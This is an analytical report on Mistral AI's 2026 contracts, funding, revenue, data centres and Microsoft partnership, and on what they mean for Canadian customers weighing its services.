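The best-documented deployment is at Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) describes a framework agreement worth up to €140 million before tax over a maximum of four years. It starts with 40,000 licences for Mistral's AI and could grow to 100,000 users at 19 organisations, including the post office and La Banque Postale. If the group spent the full amount, the cost per user would be:

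€140 million ÷ 4 years ÷ 100,000 users = €350 a year

With only 40,000 users, it would be €875. Mistral will receive less than that because the contract went to two IT companies, Sopra Steria and Computacenter, which will keep a share.

The involvement of IT companies may be the most useful part of this case for Canada. Mistral can apparently reach tens of thousands of users without sending its own engineers to every office. In Quebec, a large local IT company such as CGI could play the same role. The customer would then depend on how well that company's staff knew Mistral's products.

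### EDF, Airbus and BMW

Mistral presented three large industrial agreements at its own conference in Paris on 28 May 2026. EDF, the French electricity company, signed a five-year agreement and wants to speed up engineering work, including on its next generation of nuclear reactors. Airbus plans to use AI in aircraft, helicopters, defence and space, from design to onboard systems. BMW is working with Mistral on crash simulations.

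ActuIA acknowledged that these were demanding customers but complained that there were still few concrete contracts. The companies had described what they would work on without disclosing amounts, volumes or timetables. The criticism is fair, though few manufacturers publish what they pay for software. Some do publish the scale of their agreements. For example, the partnership Anthropic announced with the Japanese company Hitachi the same month covered about 290,000 employees.

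BMW's project gives a Canadian manufacturer the best evidence of whether Mistral can deliver. BMW is German, so it has less reason than EDF, which the French state owns, to favour a French supplier. The project should also be easy to judge, because engineers can compare the AI's predictions with a full simulation or a real crash test and count the computing hours saved. If BMW published such a comparison, buyers would learn much more from it than they did from the announcement.

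Several of Mistral's best-known customers also own part of the company. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025. BNP Paribas, whose faster identity checks Mistral advertises, took part in the September 2026 round through its investment banking arm. Bpifrance, one of the organisations in the Caisse des Dépôts contract, also took part. These investors may know Mistral unusually well, but they also gain when it wins other customers. HSBC was not among the investors Mistral named in September, so it would be a better reference for a Toronto bank.

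### Three billion euros

Mistral raised €3 billion (about US$3.5 billion) in September in a round led by Samsung Electronics. Investors valued the company at more than €21 billion, including the new money, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier.

Mistral's valuation rose by about 80%, partly because it includes the cash that investors put in. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) subtracts that €3 billion and finds that the value of the existing business rose by around 54%, from €11.7 billion to about €18 billion. This assumes that investors bought only new shares. Mistral did not specify whether existing shareholders also sold some of theirs, in which case the company received less than €3 billion.

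Mistral can afford a Canadian office. If an engineer costs US$250,000 a year, a team of 20 would cost $5 million a year, or about 0.14% of the money raised.

The sum is much less impressive next to what American developers spend on models. Anthropic had raised around $100 billion in 2026 by the time Mistral announced its round, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). That is nearly 30 times as much as Mistral raised. In October, however, Cohere was seeking a valuation close to Mistral's.

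Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, instead compares the company with Chinese developers, which have built strong models for far less money than the Americans. He told the *Financial Times* that Mistral would control an amount of computing power "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have". This is a reasonable ambition, but equal computing power does not guarantee equally good models, and the best Chinese models were still ahead of Mistral's Large 4 in late 2026.

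### Revenue and staff

Mistral's revenue is growing quickly. The research firm Sacra put it at about $400 million a year in March 2026 (Asplund, 2026, *Mistral revenue, growth, and valuation*). In September, chief financial officer Johan Bergqvist said that annual recurring revenue should reach $1 billion by December (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Mensch said he expected to beat that figure.

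Companies usually calculate annual recurring revenue by multiplying the latest month's subscriptions and similar income by twelve. A company that reaches $1 billion on this measure in December will have earned much less than that during the year. Mistral would have to grow by nearly 10% every month to get from $400 million to $1 billion in ten months. Neither figure measures profit, and a company buying chips and hiring engineers this fast may well be losing money.

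Even at its full value, the Caisse des Dépôts contract would supply only about 4% of the $1 billion. Mistral must therefore have many other paying customers, and Bergqvist said that growth was particularly strong in Asia and North America. If its 125 or so large customers provided all the revenue, each would pay an average of $8 million a year. The true average is lower because smaller customers pay too, but the figure suggests that a contract with a major Canadian bank would get the company's attention, while a town's pilot project probably wouldn't.

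Information on staff is poorer. Mistral had 1,000 employees in May 2026. *Field Hardware Engineer*, a page on the job site Simplify, gives a range of 1,001 to 5,000, which is too broad to show how fast the company has grown since. With about 1,000 people across 20 countries, Mistral would average 50 per country, and fewer outside France because many of them must be in Paris.

### Data centres in Europe

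In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for computing capacity in Europe. The money helped pay for a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and 44 megawatts (MW) of power. That chip count is more than three times what the company used to train Large 4.

Mistral wants 1,000 MW by 2030, more than the 850 MW of large data centres that Ottawa has promised for all of Canada by then.

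The $830 million loan gives a rough idea of the cost. If it had all gone to the 44 MW site, Mistral would have borrowed about $19 million per megawatt. At that rate, the remaining 956 MW would require about $18 billion, five times what the company raised in September. The estimate could be too high, because the loan also covered other capacity, or much too low, because Mistral probably paid part of the cost itself.

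Owning data centres also means Mistral has to become good at finding land and electricity, keeping thousands of chips running and replacing them before they are too old. FW.MEDIA argues that this widens Mistral's market but brings new costs, competitors and dependencies. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) is more positive. It praises how Mistral has connected research, infrastructure and software, but warns that the company could take on the difficulties of all three businesses at once.

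If the European data centres cost more than planned, Mistral might delay its newer offices to save money. A Canadian customer that runs Mistral's model on its own machines would keep the model but could lose access to Mistral's engineers.

### What Microsoft and Mistral get from each other

On 21 July 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent computing power from Mistral in Europe and to sell more of Mistral's models. The deal partly reversed an earlier arrangement. In 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that Mistral would train and run its models in Microsoft's data centres, according to Coinspeaker's *Microsoft Invests in French Startup Mistral AI to Foster AI Innovation*.

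The main terms come from Microsoft and Mistral's joint announcement (2026) and Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*.

| Part of the agreement | What Microsoft gets | What Mistral gets |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More European capacity for its own cloud and AI services | A large tenant whose payments help fund thousands of new Nvidia chips |
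| Models | More choice for customers who build AI applications with its tools | A place in Foundry and Copilot Studio, two of those tools |
| Customers' own data centres | Open models for Azure Local, its cloud software for customers' own machines | Access to organisations that already use that software, including some with no outside connection |
| Sales | A European partner for selling to regulated industries | Help from Microsoft's much larger sales force |

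The companies called the agreement "multibillion-dollar" but did not disclose its exact value or the amount of computing power, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*. Microsoft already owned a small part of Mistral and bought no new shares in July or in the September round. That may have been deliberate, since EU competition authorities had examined the relationship before, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*.

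### Does Microsoft's money make Mistral dependent?

The agreement strengthens Mistral financially, because a company can borrow billions for data centres more easily if Microsoft has already agreed to rent part of them. Mistral keeps control of the buildings and the chips, and Microsoft gained no new voting power.

However, Mistral becomes more dependent on one customer, Microsoft. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, compares Microsoft to a shopping centre's anchor tenant, the shop whose rent makes the development possible. Patience (2026) writes in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* that the commitment follows the production of one generation of Nvidia chips, Vera Rubin, and is not a fixed multi-year contract.

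Suppose, for illustration, that a group of data centres costs Mistral €1 billion a year and Microsoft's rent covers €600 million. If Microsoft left when a newer chip came out, Mistral would still owe its lenders and would have to find new tenants for most of the space, even though its chips were no longer the best available. Microsoft could use the possibility of leaving to negotiate a lower price, even if it owned no shares in Mistral.

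The agreement's effect on Canadian customers depends on how they get Mistral's models. It makes no difference to an agency that has downloaded a model and runs it without Microsoft's software. An agency that uses Mistral through Microsoft's cloud has an American supplier, with the legal risks that brings. The same is probably true of Microsoft customers who use Mistral's data centres in France, because Microsoft still provides the service.

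Microsoft could also help Mistral sell in Canada before Mistral has many staff there. Medium 3.5 is available worldwide in Copilot Studio, so a Quebec agency that already uses Microsoft's tools could try it without waiting for an engineer from Montreal. But Patience notes that Microsoft treats Mistral as one option alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and its own models. Microsoft's salespeople in Canada therefore have no obvious reason to recommend Mistral first.

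### No announced data centre in Canada

Mistral does not appear to have announced any computing capacity in Canada. In September, its chief revenue officer, Janiewicz, described to Hemmadi an expansion that consisted of offices, staff and customers. The building plans in Mistral's July agreement with Microsoft are all for Europe.

Anthropic, an American rival, may well have data-centre capacity in Canada before Mistral does. It is the client for a 95 MW data centre in Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, that should open in late 2027 (McIntyre, 2026, *Anthropic revealed as client for EverWind's $10B Nova Scotia data centre*). The site would have more than twice the power of Mistral's at Bruyères-le-Châtel. But Anthropic's customers would still have an American supplier.

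Mistral could offer a Canadian service by renting machines from a Canadian operator rather than building its own facilities. It is less likely to get capacity from the 500 MW of sovereign computing that, as Nichols reported, Ottawa promised in November. That capacity is partly meant for small start-ups, and a foreign company worth €21 billion would have a weak claim to it.

The lack of a Canadian site matters little to a large bank that plans to run the model on its own machines, but more to a small city that wants its data to stay in Canada and has no specialists to run a server. Until Mistral finds a Canadian host, the city would have to use a Mistral model through another company's cloud or choose a different supplier. Cohere, which is building Canadian infrastructure with Bell, could make such a customer a better offer.

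### Singapore and the shortage of engineers

When Mistral opened its Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore in November 2026, it planned to double its regional staff to 200, which implied that it already had about 100 people in the region. Simplify had listed a plan for 100 employees in Singapore by the end of 2026. Mistral seems to have roughly kept to that plan, although its staff of about 100 covered the whole region, not just Singapore. Outsiders can compare Mistral's expansion plans with its results in only a few cases, and this one is encouraging for Montreal.

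It also shows how much competition Montreal faces inside the company. If forward-deployed engineers and scientists remain about 70% of the team as it doubles, Mistral will need about 70 more of them in Asia by 2027. Singapore will also be an "extended Science Hub", where researchers develop models for the region's governments, manufacturers and robotics companies. Mistral wants the same mix of researchers and deployment engineers in Montreal.

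The Montreal and Singapore offices will compete mostly for experienced employees who are willing to move, because these employees know the products and can train new staff. They can't easily do this remotely, since Singapore is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Montreal. The offices will compete less for other recruits, as a McGill graduate who wants to stay in Montreal won't take a job in Singapore, and a bank in Toronto needs engineers who can visit. Luxembourg, BMW and the French armed forces also need experienced people, and they signed before any Canadian customer that Mistral has named.

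Mistral will probably send its best engineers where it has signed contracts. In Singapore, its work with the defence ministry came before the large office. Its only public agreement in Canada is non-binding, so Mistral may hesitate to station many engineers there. But Canadian buyers may not want to sign until they can meet the people who would do the work. One large contract with a bank could be enough to break this deadlock.

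Before signing, a buyer could ask which engineers would work on its project, how many other customers they also serve and who would replace them if they left. It could then write the answers into the contract and include a price cut if Mistral failed to provide the promised staff.
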